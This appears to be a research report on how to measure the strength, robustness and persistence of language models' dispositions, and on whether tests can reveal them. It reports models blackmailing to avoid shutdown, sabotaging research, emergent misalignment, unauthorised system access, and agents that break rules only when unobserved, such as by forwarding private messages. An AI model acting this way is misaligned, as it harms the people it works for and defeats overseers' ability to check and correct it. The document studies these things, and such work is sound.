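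The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but passed an average of only 85.8% of families. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, getting 97.8% right on a single try and passing 92.4% of families. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5% of families, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, and the weakest model passed 18.6%. The top five could all solve every family at least once, so their failures give little support to sceptics who use the Robustness Strategy to argue that models lack a capacity altogether.

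The fall from 97.8% to 92.4% could come from inconsistent answers when a question is repeated or from wrong answers when it is varied. If a model sometimes misses a question it usually gets right, its disposition to answer that question correctly is not fully strong. If it always gets the original right but always misses one variant, its disposition is strong in the original circumstances but not robust.

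Astra got 2.2% of answers wrong and failed 7.6% of families. If its mistakes were independent and equally likely on every question, it would have passed only about 70% of families, because 0.978¹⁶ is about 0.70. It passed 92.4%, so its mistakes must cluster in a few families. On average, about 4.6 of the 16 answers in a failed family were wrong (2.2 / 7.6 × 16).

That number fits both explanations. The model might miss one question in the family on all four tries, or it might miss each of the four questions about once. The share of individual questions that the model gets right on all four tries would distinguish the two, and Kelly and colleagues define this score alongside the one for families. Astra's headline scores show only that it lies between 92.4% and 97.8%. The whole fall would come from differences between the variants if the score is 97.8%, and from repetition if it is 92.4%.

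The headline scores also exaggerate how much the leading models differ in robustness. Their single-try scores are within about two points of each other, while their family scores range from 80.5% to 92.4%. But a model that is wrong 4% of the time makes about twice as many mistakes as one that is wrong 2% of the time, and it would fail about twice as many families if its mistakes clustered in the same way. Small differences in single-try accuracy could therefore account for much of the range in family scores, even if the models were equally robust.

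The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. People also missed some of the questions. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than it did with text.

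### Consistency and robustness in AI agents

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured the effects of repetition and of changed conditions separately. They studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks through actions such as browsing the web or issuing refunds. The study covered 15 models dating from early 2024 to mid-2026 and used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates customer service.

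Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions in five ways, made the agent's tools fail with 20% probability, and changed the format of its tools and data.

For each task, consistency over the repeated runs is

(2p − 1)²,

where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. An agent that succeeds every time scores 1, one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so consistency is not the same as strength. Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its original accuracy, with a maximum of 1. If accuracy falls from 80% to 72%, robustness is 0.9.

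Consistency was low for all the models, but most of them handled tool failures and format changes almost perfectly. Rewording affected some models more than others. Larger models were generally more robust than smaller ones, but often no more consistent and sometimes less so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models' results vary more from run to run because these models have more ways to approach a task. These results are good evidence for measuring consistency and robustness separately, although the benchmarks cover a narrow range of tasks and the changes were fairly mild. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also treats them as separate aspects of reliability.

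On GAIA, robustness had no systematic relationship with task difficulty. This need not contradict the finding that robustness follows mastery, because the two studies measured different things. If an agent solved only tasks 1 to 50 out of 100 with the original instructions, and only tasks 51 to 100 with reworded ones, its accuracy would be 50% both times. Its robustness would therefore be perfect by the agent study's measure, but zero by a measure based on matching results, because the result changed on every task.

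Ashury-Tahan and colleagues similarly found that changing the questions usually had little effect on a model's average accuracy, even on hard datasets where many individual answers changed. If they had used the ratio from the agent study, their models would probably have looked robust on both hard and easy tasks. A company that handles thousands of similar requests may care mainly about the average, but a customer who needs a refund cares whether the agent would still handle that request correctly if it were worded differently.

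### An experiment that would decide

If robustness follows from mastery, models that are equally reliable under familiar conditions should be about equally reliable when conditions change. To test this, researchers could train 20 copies of a model that differ only in random details, as in the experiment with BERT. They would ask each copy every question 20 times in its original form and keep only the questions that every copy nearly always got right. Strength on these questions would then be high and roughly equal across the copies.

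The researchers would then change the remaining questions, sometimes altering only the wording and sometimes removing a pattern that the copies might be using as a shortcut, as swapping the nurse and the pilot does. They would also need to repeat each changed question about 20 times, so that a chance mistake wouldn't look like sensitivity to the change.

If all the copies stayed above 95% on both kinds of question, mastery would be enough for robustness to these changes. If they stayed accurate on reworded questions but their scores differed widely on questions without the shortcut, mastery would make a model robust only when the patterns it relies on remain in place. The second result seems more likely, because a copy that uses a reliable shortcut can get every familiar question right. The BERT experiment can't settle this, since its copies still missed about 16% of the familiar questions.

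## What training for good conduct gives a language model

Good conduct is a propensity, Voudouris and colleagues' term for what a language model tends to do, whereas accuracy concerns what it can do. Developers train models to be honest and harmless in a limited set of conversations, then release them for use in millions of others. This training may dispose a model to behave well in a wide range of situations, or only in those like the ones in training, as when a dog learns to sit only in kitchens. Experiments from 2026 suggest that either can happen, depending largely on what the training examples contain.

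During *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Developers then *fine-tune* it by training it further on a smaller set of examples. They also use *reinforcement learning*, which scores the model's own responses and makes the high-scoring kinds more likely.

### Cases like the test, and advice to others

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in invented dilemmas. In one, a model that handles email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair.

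Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways of removing this behaviour. They used three tests, one each for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, that gave the model a tempting chance to do these things. Claude Sonnet 4 took the chance 22% of the time on average.

The researchers first generated thousands of similar dilemmas, kept about 10,000 responses in which the model behaved well, and trained it on those. The rate of bad behaviour fell only to 15%. They then instructed the model to weigh the ethics of the situation, collected new responses, and removed the instruction before training. The model behaved well in both sets, but it explained why more often in the second. Training on the second set reduced the rate to about 3%, or to 1% with nearly three times as much data.

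In another set of examples, less like the test, a user faced the dilemma and asked for advice, so the model never had to act. Claude drafted each response and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's *constitution*, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas like the test. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the rate was 19%.

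| Situations in the training examples | Misconduct, ordinary good responses | Misconduct, responses improved to show better reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Like the test | 15% | 3% |
| Users asking for advice | 19% | about 1% |

On these figures, the quality of the responses mattered more than how closely the situations resembled the test. The comparison is rough because the sets that resembled the test were about ten times larger, and even the advice that Claude didn't rewrite came from a model told to follow the constitution.

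Two methods reached 1%, but the score mostly measures strength in the model trained on similar dilemmas, since the test circumstances are nearly those of training, and is evidence of robustness in the model that had only given advice. The two models also differed in a separate automated audit of many other kinds of misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct in the audit, while the advice-trained model did best overall.

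Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on such dilemmas. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment.

### Documents, stories and unused tools

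Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail came from a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good conduct used conversations in which the model had no tools. In their view, when it had to read emails and take actions, it reverted to what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI in a dramatic story behaves. In one test, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so its good conduct depended partly on the name.

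If this explanation is right, changing the model's expectations about AIs should help even without examples of the right action. The researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on invented stories in which AIs behave well, none of them aimed at the blackmail test. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, so the training carried over to a new situation, but the remaining rate is still too high for the model to be relied on. These figures aren't comparable with Sonnet 4's because these models had only brief conversational training after pretraining.

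The model also improved somewhat faster on the three tests when the researchers varied details of the training that seemed irrelevant. They added descriptions of tools to conversations where no tool was useful, and made the opening instructions more varied. Training a dog in several rooms may work the same way, by teaching it that the room doesn't matter.

All of these results concern robustness. Kutasov and colleagues also tested persistence by putting document-trained models through reinforcement learning, and the improvement survived. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, which the documents also encouraged, so this is weak evidence that the improvement would survive training that didn't reward it.

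### Rewarding good traits

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded good conduct directly. They chose 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and generated realistic conversations in 12 areas, including health, law and engineering. In one conversation, a user has 50 minutes to make the status lights on 620 warehouse robots look brighter for important visitors. A good response avoids a risky update to the whole fleet.

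These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning. A baseline model had the same amount of training without them. On new conversations of the same kind, the trait-trained model scored 0.61 and the baseline 0.41, a gain in strength. The researchers also gave both models 53 tests that other people or teams had built independently, on matters such as deception, cheating and medical safety. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and its average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the differences in its favour were statistically significant, compared with three of those in the baseline's favour.

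In a stricter test of robustness, the 5% contained only conversations about health. The resulting model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On a test of whether models cheat on impossible programming tasks, the score rose from 0.14 to 0.40, where 1 is best, which is a large effect for training on medical conversations. But an owner who requires 0.9 would still reject the model, just as dog B's owner cannot rely on it at the kerb. The number of tests on which a model improves shows how widely its response curve has risen, but doesn't show how often the model is now good enough.

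The reward mattered more than the conversations. When the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests. With the original reward, it had improved on seven of them.

The trait-trained model refused in 23.9% of responses on the conduct tests, against 13.2% for the baseline. This could make it look better than it is, since even a model that refused every request would look robustly harmless. But refusals don't explain the whole gain, because when neither model refused, the trait-trained one still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

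The gain was smaller on the 16 of the 53 tests that draw on real users' conversations. It averaged 3.6 points there, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The tests also differ in subject, so this doesn't show that realism caused the difference, but it is a reason not to expect a 9-point gain in ordinary use.

Jagadeesh and colleagues suspect that a few general tendencies explain many kinds of good conduct. As evidence, they compared OpenAI models on a large set of existing tests. The average correlation between two tests was about 0.11, which is above chance but lower than the 0.20 between honesty tests on schoolchildren. Neither correlation measures robustness directly, and the training experiments are much better evidence of broad tendencies.

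The paper uses "persistence" for resistance to any attempt to make a model behave badly, including an instruction to play a bad character. An instruction changes the circumstances but not the model, so in this report's terms it tests robustness. When told to act as a careless medical adviser, the baseline model's score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's score fell only from 0.455 to 0.336. Both models improved by about the same amount when told to act as a careful adviser, so the training had not simply made the model ignore instructions.

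### A less hopeful assessment

Lindsey (2026), a member of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, is more pessimistic. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

This is a judgment rather than an experiment, but the team helps investigate misbehaviour by Claude models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, and a fourth in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic blames its own security as well as the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness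 to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Lindsey's assessment and the two sets of experiments conflict less than they seem to. The experiments show that some methods generalize further than others, or further than no such training, while Lindsey is describing how much remains after a company has used its methods on its best models. Kutasov and colleagues say that they can't rule out harmful autonomous actions in situations their tests miss, and that their methods may become less effective as models become more capable. The incidents and Lindsey's remark show that the good conduct has gaps in places that matter, but not how narrow it is, because neither gives a rate.

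### Holding firm for different reasons

The gaps in a model's good conduct may depend on why it behaves well. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, asked three small open models about climate change, vaccines and evolution, with a user who was either neutral or strongly sceptical. An honest model should keep saying what the evidence supports, whatever the user seems to want.

In single exchanges about climate change, none of the models retreated from the scientific consensus when the user was sceptical. Llama used about three times as much language asserting it, Qwen used somewhat more, in a softer tone, and Mistral hardly changed.

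Cheon then trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether the user was neutral or sceptical. They were right every time for Llama and Qwen but at most 72% of the time for Mistral, compared with 50% for guessing. Cheon concludes that Qwen keeps its position despite representing the user's scepticism, whereas Mistral seems steady only because it barely represents it. Similarly, one dog may stay seated near a squirrel because it resists the urge to chase, and another because it hasn't noticed the squirrel.

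The models then failed in different cases. Over five rounds of increasing scepticism about climate change, Qwen's statements weakened the most, while Mistral began to assert the consensus more strongly. Llama stated facts less firmly but rebutted myths more firmly, so its average stayed almost level. On vaccines, Llama rebutted myths less firmly when the user was sceptical, the opposite of what it had done on climate change. Qwen stated facts about vaccines much as it had stated facts about climate change.

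Cheon expects a model that registers the pressure and resists it to be more dependable than one that doesn't notice it. That fits Qwen's steadiness across subjects but not the long conversations, in which Qwen gave way and Mistral did not. It is too early to say which kind of steadiness is better, because the study of long conversations used few questions and Cheon's attempt to change Llama's behaviour by altering its internal activity was inconclusive. But two models that both held firm against a single sceptical question behaved differently under more pressure, and their answers to that question did not indicate that they would.

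### When bad conduct spreads

Narrow training can also produce broad dispositions that nobody wanted. Jagadeesh and colleagues, recounting experiments published in 2025, report that models trained to write insecure code may begin to give harmful advice, deceive people or sabotage safety research. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it occurs in models of different families and sizes, and even when fine-tuning makes only a very small adjustment to the model.

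One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and that narrow training on bad behaviour makes it adopt a bad one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests this directly. The researchers identified a small part of a model's internal activity that seemed to correspond to such a character and blocked it throughout the narrow fine-tuning. This reduced the share of bad responses to a wide range of questions from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random part of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the activity they had first identified to a model that had not had the narrow training also made that model misbehave broadly.

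That is good evidence that the narrow training drew on something already in this model. It may also explain why a little training can have such wide effects, good or bad. At 27.7%, however, the bad conduct was wide but unreliable, like dog B's obedience.

Some researchers doubt that the effect is so robust. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that narrow training produced misconduct, but that the results were highly sensitive to minor features of the training data. The almost immediate recovery that models seemed to make after a few good examples depended largely on differences in response length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make models misbehave and recover repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* offers a way to check for such artefacts by pairing each harmful set of examples with a matched harmless one and measuring eight kinds of misconduct before and after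 training.

Robustness and persistence are desirable only in a disposition worth having. A disposition to deceive in many situations is worse than one confined to computer code, and Jagadeesh and colleagues warn that methods for entrenching a good character could also entrench a bad one.

### Surviving later training

Emergent misalignment also provides a hard test of persistence, because researchers can give a well-behaved model narrow training in bad behaviour and see how much good conduct is left. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice. One had already had the training in beneficial traits, and the other had had no reinforcement learning at all. Both scores fell on every test:

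| Test | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall after trait training |
|---|---|---|
| Health conversations | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Professional health conversations | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misconduct | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's values and aims | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The harmful training nearly always made medical answers worse, as intended, but the harm spread much less beyond them in the trait-trained model. This result does concern persistence, since the training changed the models themselves, though it doesn't show that the beneficial traits made the difference. The researchers acknowledge that any long course of reinforcement learning might make a model's habits harder to change, and they didn't put their usual baseline through the same harmful training.

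Good conduct can also fade when nobody attacks it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, taught a small Llama model compassion for animals in two ways. One version read synthetic documents, many of them in the style of institutional reports, that treated animal welfare as a normal part of good decisions. The other learned from questions with compassionate answers. Both then had further training on ordinary questions and answers unrelated to animals. Their scores on a test of reasoning about animal welfare were:

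| Unrelated examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' large advantage had disappeared after 5,000 examples. The score also reflects something other than compassion, because the second model gained 11 points from training unrelated to animals. The documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text as the answers, so their early lead may have come as much from the amount of text as from its format.

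The disposition extended beyond the subjects of the training documents. In another experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh used documents that never mentioned people, yet the models also became more compassionate towards people than models trained on documents about urban density. This difference remained after later training on ordinary conversation. They also cite work by Tice and colleagues in which the effects of such documents survived later fine-tuning, and suggest that the order of the training stages might explain the disagreement.

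The content of the later training also matters. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started *Helpfulness Hurts* with a compassion-trained model that scored 60.2% on the English questions of a newer version of the test. It scored 35.7% after further training on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness, but 65.2% when the 5,000 examples were of programming instead. The ordering was the same in other languages, although all the later training was in English.

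A claim that a disposition is persistent is therefore incomplete unless we specify what the disposition has to survive, just as a claim about robustness needs a stated level. Seawell and colleagues did not include a model without compassion training in their main comparisons, and it would help to know how such a model responds to the same two courses. The helpfulness examples also lowered scores on more general moral questions in English, so part of the fall may come from a change in how the model answers questions in general.

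### What the better methods share

The methods whose effects generalised furthest gave the model a way to learn why a response is good. The advice conversations explained the reasons for a choice, and the stories described how a character reached one. OpenAI rewarded responses according to criteria written for each trait, and a more general reward on the same conversations had no measurable effect. Anthropic reports a related result in *Model Spec Midtraining*, where training in good conduct generalised better after models had learned the contents of a document describing how they should behave.

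Most of these methods also used varied situations, but variety seems less necessary. OpenAI's training on health alone improved conduct in programming, and explanations cut misconduct from 15% to 3% even when every example resembled the test.

None of these studies compares training methods after bringing the dispositions they produce to equal strength. Kutasov and colleagues came closest, with two models that both misbehaved about 1% of the time on the same tests, but one had trained on 28 times as much data and on cases like those in the tests. A cleaner experiment would train four identical copies of one model, each on a different set of examples of the same size. The situations in each set would be either uniform or varied, and the responses would either show only the right action or also explain it. Each copy's training would stop when it behaved well in, say, 95% of new cases of the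 kind it had trained on.

The researchers would then test all four copies in situations unlike any of the training sets. If the copies that had learned from explanations did better there, explanation would increase robustness and not just strength. Next, the researchers would give every copy the same further training, once with harmless examples and once with harmful ones, and repeat the tests. If the lead disappeared, explanation would have extended good conduct to more situations without making it more lasting.

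Such an experiment could cover only a sample of situations. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a central research question is how well measurements of conduct carry over to unfamiliar situations. They would carry over less well if, as some argue, training favours models that behave well only when they expect someone to check.

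## Whether tests can show how robust a disposition is

Repeating a test shows how strong a disposition is in the circumstances of the test. Robustness also depends on untested circumstances, so a tester needs some reason to think that these resemble the tested ones in the ways that affect the behaviour. Such a reason is hardest to find when the behaviour depends on something that every test contains.

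### What 3,000 clean trials show

Suppose a dog obeys 3,000 commands in a row. If its failure rate were *p* and the trials were independent, the probability of such a run would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That is about 5% when *p* is 0.1%, and less when *p* is higher. We can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. For *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

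Medical researchers use the rule when no patient in a drug trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them also to ask how thoroughly the trial's investigators looked for side effects, since they may have found none because they didn't check properly.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to the sets of harmful requests that developers use to test language models. If a model refuses all 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely used set, its failure rate on requests of that kind is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. But a model that fails 0.1% of the time would also refuse all 520 in about 59% of attempts. A set of this size is large enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%, which takes about 300 requests, but much too small to rule out 0.01%, which takes about 30,000.

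These numbers are valid only if the trials are independent. Test writers often produce many requests from one template, and a model that refuses one version will tend to refuse the others. As a rough correction, Kaur divides the number of requests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of requests per template and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same template. With 25 requests per template and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 requests are equivalent to about 880 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%.

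More seriously, the limit holds only for circumstances sampled in the same way as the trials. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car tested in very little snow and a customer who drives only in a snowy region. Suppose the car completes 3,000 test trips without a failure, 30 of them in snow. Its failure rate on that mix of trips is below about 0.1%, but the 30 snowy trips only show that its failure rate in snow is below about 10%. If none of the trips had been in snow, the tests would set no limit on the failure rate for this customer.

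Testers can add snow to their tests if they know it is missing. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) consider failures that nobody has thought of. They ask how likely the next session is to produce a new kind of failure. Naturalists face a similar question about species. If they have seen 1,000 animals, and 5 of those are each the only one of its species they have seen, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is about 5 in 1,000.

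Li and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure. The limit stays valid even if developers check it after every session and stop testing as soon as it is low enough. However, the test sessions have to come from the same mix as real use, or differ from it in a known way, so the method can't account for circumstances that users will meet but testers don't know about.

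### Clever Hans

In Berlin in 1904, a horse called Hans seemed able to read, do arithmetic and recognise musical notes. He gave most of his answers by tapping a hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed the abilities were real.

In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst compared questions whose answers the questioner knew with ones whose answers he did not. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so neither knew the total. Pfungst alternated the two kinds so that tiredness or an unfamiliar set-up couldn't explain the difference.

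| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word on a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Hans evidently needed something from the questioner. Pfungst used blinders to find out whether Hans had to see it. Hans kept trying to look round them, so Pfungst separately recorded the tests in which it was unclear whether Hans had seen the questioner.

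| Could Hans see the questioner? | Correct with small blinders | Correct with large blinders |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 82% of 44 | 89% of 56 |
| Uncertain | 72% of 39 | 18% of 11 |
| No | 24% of 25 | 6% of 35 |

The tests with large blinders showed that Hans needed to see the questioner. Von Osten counted the uncertain tests as ones in which Hans could not see. By that count, Hans with small blinders was right about 53% of the time without seeing the questioner, which would wrongly suggest that he didn't need to.

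Hans was responding to tiny movements that people made without realising it. After asking a question, they leaned forward slightly and he began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up a little and he stopped. Pfungst found that he could control the tapping by making these movements on purpose, even without asking a question.

Hans did have a strong disposition, but it was triggered by the questioner's movement, not by the question. Ordinary demonstrations could not reveal this because the questioner was visible and knew the answer. Another 3,000 questions of the same kind would have given a more precise estimate of how often Hans was right in demonstrations, but they would not have shown that he would fail if he couldn't see the questioner.

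Varying a suspected cause is not always enough either. Hans's owner, von Osten, believed the horse could hear questions that von Osten spoke only inwardly. When von Osten tried to block the sound, for example by covering the horse's ears, Hans was wrong in 19 of 20 tests. When he let the sound through, Hans was right in all 28. But when Pfungst repeated the experiment, Hans gave some correct answers with the sound supposedly blocked, and did just as well when Pfungst didn't speak the question even inwardly. Pfungst attributes von Osten's results to autosuggestion. Von Osten expected Hans to fail in certain tests and seems to have caused the failures himself.

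### Conduct that nobody notices

A language model's good conduct might likewise depend on signs that it is being tested. Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, review experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which models could often tell tests from real use, and some behaved differently when they recognised a test. But recognising a test often makes no difference, and when it does, the model's conduct can improve or worsen.

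Baum and colleagues argue that current training favours models that follow rules only when someone would notice a violation, much as drivers slow down for a speed camera. They don't assume that models have hidden goals of their own. Their argument has seven premises:

1. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and it can reward behaviour only in sessions that someone or something scores.
2. A reward can teach a rule only as a price for breaking it, which a large enough gain can outweigh.
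3. A model pays this price only when the scoring registers the violation.
4. Training also rewards finishing the task, and in some scored sessions the only way to finish is a violation that the scoring misses.
5. Agents in real use mostly work in unscored sessions. They can often tell whether anyone would notice a violation, can sometimes affect whether anyone does, and may stand to gain more from one than they ever did in training.
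6. For some rules, such as keeping confidences, no benefit to the task should justify a violation.
7. Relying on a model to follow these rules requires evidence of what it does when nobody would notice, and no such evidence is currently available.

Baum and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that negotiates deals by email and must not disclose private messages. Suppose, to add some numbers, that training includes 1,000 deals and gives one point for each deal the agent closes. It can close 980 honestly, but it can close the other 20 only by forwarding a private message, which the reviewer will miss. An agent that always keeps confidences earns 980 points, while one that breaks them only when the reviewer will miss it earns 1,000. Training therefore favours the second agent, even though the reviewer's records contain no violations by either.

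The second agent has to predict which violations the reviewer will miss. If an undetected violation earns 1 point and a detected one loses 9, breaking the rule raises the expected score only when the chance of detection is below 10%. An agent that predicted detection badly could lose more points than it gained, and training would then favour the honest one. Baum and colleagues accept that the size of the effect is an empirical question, and note that a bias towards simple solutions would favour a model that doesn't assess whether it is being watched. The argument therefore identifies a pressure on training, but doesn't show that this pressure has shaped any particular model.

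Their stronger claim, about tests, is that no behavioural evidence can show how a model acts when nobody would notice, because anyone who recorded its violations would have noticed them. That is true by definition, but a model can respond only to signs of whether someone would notice. A test that hides those signs can still record how the model acts without them, as a hidden speed camera records the speed of drivers who think nobody is watching.

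Baum and colleagues reply that good behaviour in a disguised test is reassuring only if the model couldn't see through the disguise, and that no test can prove it couldn't. They are right that this can't be proved, but researchers can gather evidence for it by measuring how well models and people distinguish disguised tests from real sessions. If neither does better than chance, good behaviour in the disguised tests counts for more. Baum and colleagues agree that bad behaviour is informative whether or not the model saw through the disguise.

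Companies could also audit real use. If reviewers thoroughly examined 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and found no violations, the rule of three would apply to real use, including sessions in which the model thought nobody would check. Baum and colleagues object that monitoring after release finds only harms large enough to surface. This is a good objection to waiting for complaints, but it is weaker against random audits. Audits would still miss violations that an agent had hidden from its own records, and if developers used the audit results in training, a model might learn what reviewers miss.

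If audits of several models found about as many violations as disguised tests had, that would count against the claim that tests reveal nothing about unnoticed conduct. But if audits found many violations by models that had passed such tests, developers would have much less reason to trust the tests.

### Making some acts unavailable

Baum and colleagues conclude that developers should remove the option of breaking any rule that no gain should outweigh. For example, developers can prevent an agent from reading a file by not giving it access. The email agent could write freely to approved recipients, but a person would have to approve any message to someone else.

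Baum and colleagues argue that such barriers are easier to test than a model's dispositions, because a file permission works the same way whether or not anyone is watching. But barriers can't stop everything. An agent might paraphrase a secret in a message to an approved recipient, and recognising the paraphrase would probably take another learned system, which the agent might find ways to fool. Manipulation and misleading emphasis are also hard to define in advance, so they accept that preventing these will still depend partly on the model's dispositions, with human oversight.

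There is a case for barriers even if models can't recognise tests. If 3,000 trials perfectly represent real use and none fails, the failure rate could still be close to 0.1%, or about 1,000 failures in a million sessions. That rate may be acceptable when the failure is a clumsy email, but not when it is a transfer of someone's savings. Barriers also have drawbacks, so the case for them is strongest for acts that are easy to specify and very harmful.

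Better audit results would not by themselves change Baum and colleagues' conclusion. They object to relying on a penalty even when every violation is noticed, because a large enough gain could still outweigh it. They would need evidence that a model does not weigh the gain at all, which a low failure rate seems unlikely to provide.

### Extrapolating from measured causes

Voudouris and colleagues are more optimistic about learning what a system would do in untested conditions. Engineers estimate the strength of a material without loading every piece until it breaks. Similarly, researchers could identify what causes a behaviour, measure its effect in safe tests, and extrapolate to conditions that are too dangerous to test. For example, they could study harmless tasks that make the same demands as a cyberattack.

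Pfungst's work supports this approach. Once he knew that Hans responded to head movements, he could predict failure whenever Hans couldn't see the questioner, whatever the place or question. Knowing the cause is a better basis for judging robustness than thousands of correct answers in the courtyard. However, von Osten's experiments show how convincing a mistaken theory can be when the real cause varies along with the suspected one.

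Extrapolation can also fail even when we have identified the right cause. Suppose a spring stretches 1 centimetre for each kilogram up to 5 kilograms. Extrapolation predicts that it will stretch 10 centimetres under 10 kilograms, but it may deform permanently at 8. Engineers know roughly where this happens because they have tested similar springs to destruction. AI researchers still lack a comparable theory, and Voudouris and colleagues say the main scientific challenge is to find features that safe and dangerous tasks share.

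Suppose researchers find that misconduct rises from 1% to 2% to 3% as they make signs of oversight fainter, and predict 4% with no signs. Baum and colleagues could answer that all these measurements come from tests, and that the model may recognise tests by features the researchers never varied. If so, the rate in real use could be very different from 4%.

The best evidence that test results extrapolate would be successful predictions. Researchers could publish a predicted response curve, then compare it with behaviour in audited real use or in new situations chosen by someone else. Repeated success would give critics good reason to trust the measured causes. If the predictions succeeded in new tests but kept failing in real use, that would suggest something about testing affects the behaviour.

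### Perturbation and recovery

Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, proposes a test that could tell apart two systems that behave the same way. The paper draws on Aristotle's distinction between someone who acts well because their feelings and reasons agree and someone who acts well against their inclinations. The two may do the same thing on a single occasion.

Researchers would disturb the system's internal activity for a sustained period, then stop and see whether its good conduct returned. They would do the same to a control system that behaves equally well in ordinary tests but for a different reason. If the first system learned honesty through training, for example, the control might only have an instruction to be honest, or might have learned to behave well only in response to signs of a test. During recovery, researchers would not repeat the original instruction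 or any cue associated with reward.

The test needs a control because almost any system may drift back when the disturbance stops. If the control recovers in the same way as the system being tested, the test hasn't distinguished them. Recovery also doesn't show that a disposition is good, since a tendency to deceive could return just as reliably.

Zare reports no results, so suppose that two models, one trained to be honest and the other instructed to be, are each honest in 98% of ordinary tests. Researchers push both towards deception for 50 exchanges, then stop. Over the next 20 exchanges, the trained model returns to 97% honesty and the instructed one only to 70%. This would show that the models differed despite their equal scores, but not how either would behave with a new kind of user or when it thought nobody was watching.

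It is also unclear what recovery would measure in an ordinary chatbot. Zare accepts that a model without lasting memory returns to a stable state only in a largely figurative sense. Once the researchers stop altering the model's internal activity, the disturbance remains mainly in the text of the conversation, including the model's own dishonest answers, and starting a new conversation would remove that text. The test would therefore mostly measure robustness to a bad conversation history. To measure persistence, researchers would need to change the model through further training or give it lasting memories.

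The proposal would be more convincing if researchers could use recovery to distinguish models known to behave well for different reasons, and then to predict which unfamiliar models would fail in new situations. If models with matching recovery often behaved differently in real use, the test would provide little evidence about robustness beyond the conditions it covered.

### Evidence from inside the model

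Internal evidence could help when outputs look the same. Suppose a model behaves badly only in response to a cue that appears in one test input out of 10,000. A thousand randomly chosen tests would miss the cue about 90% of the time, and the model would then look identical to a safe one. If the cue is common in real use, the results could be badly misleading. Srivastava shows that, in the worst case, no analysis of the test outputs can tell the two models apart, because those outputs are the same.

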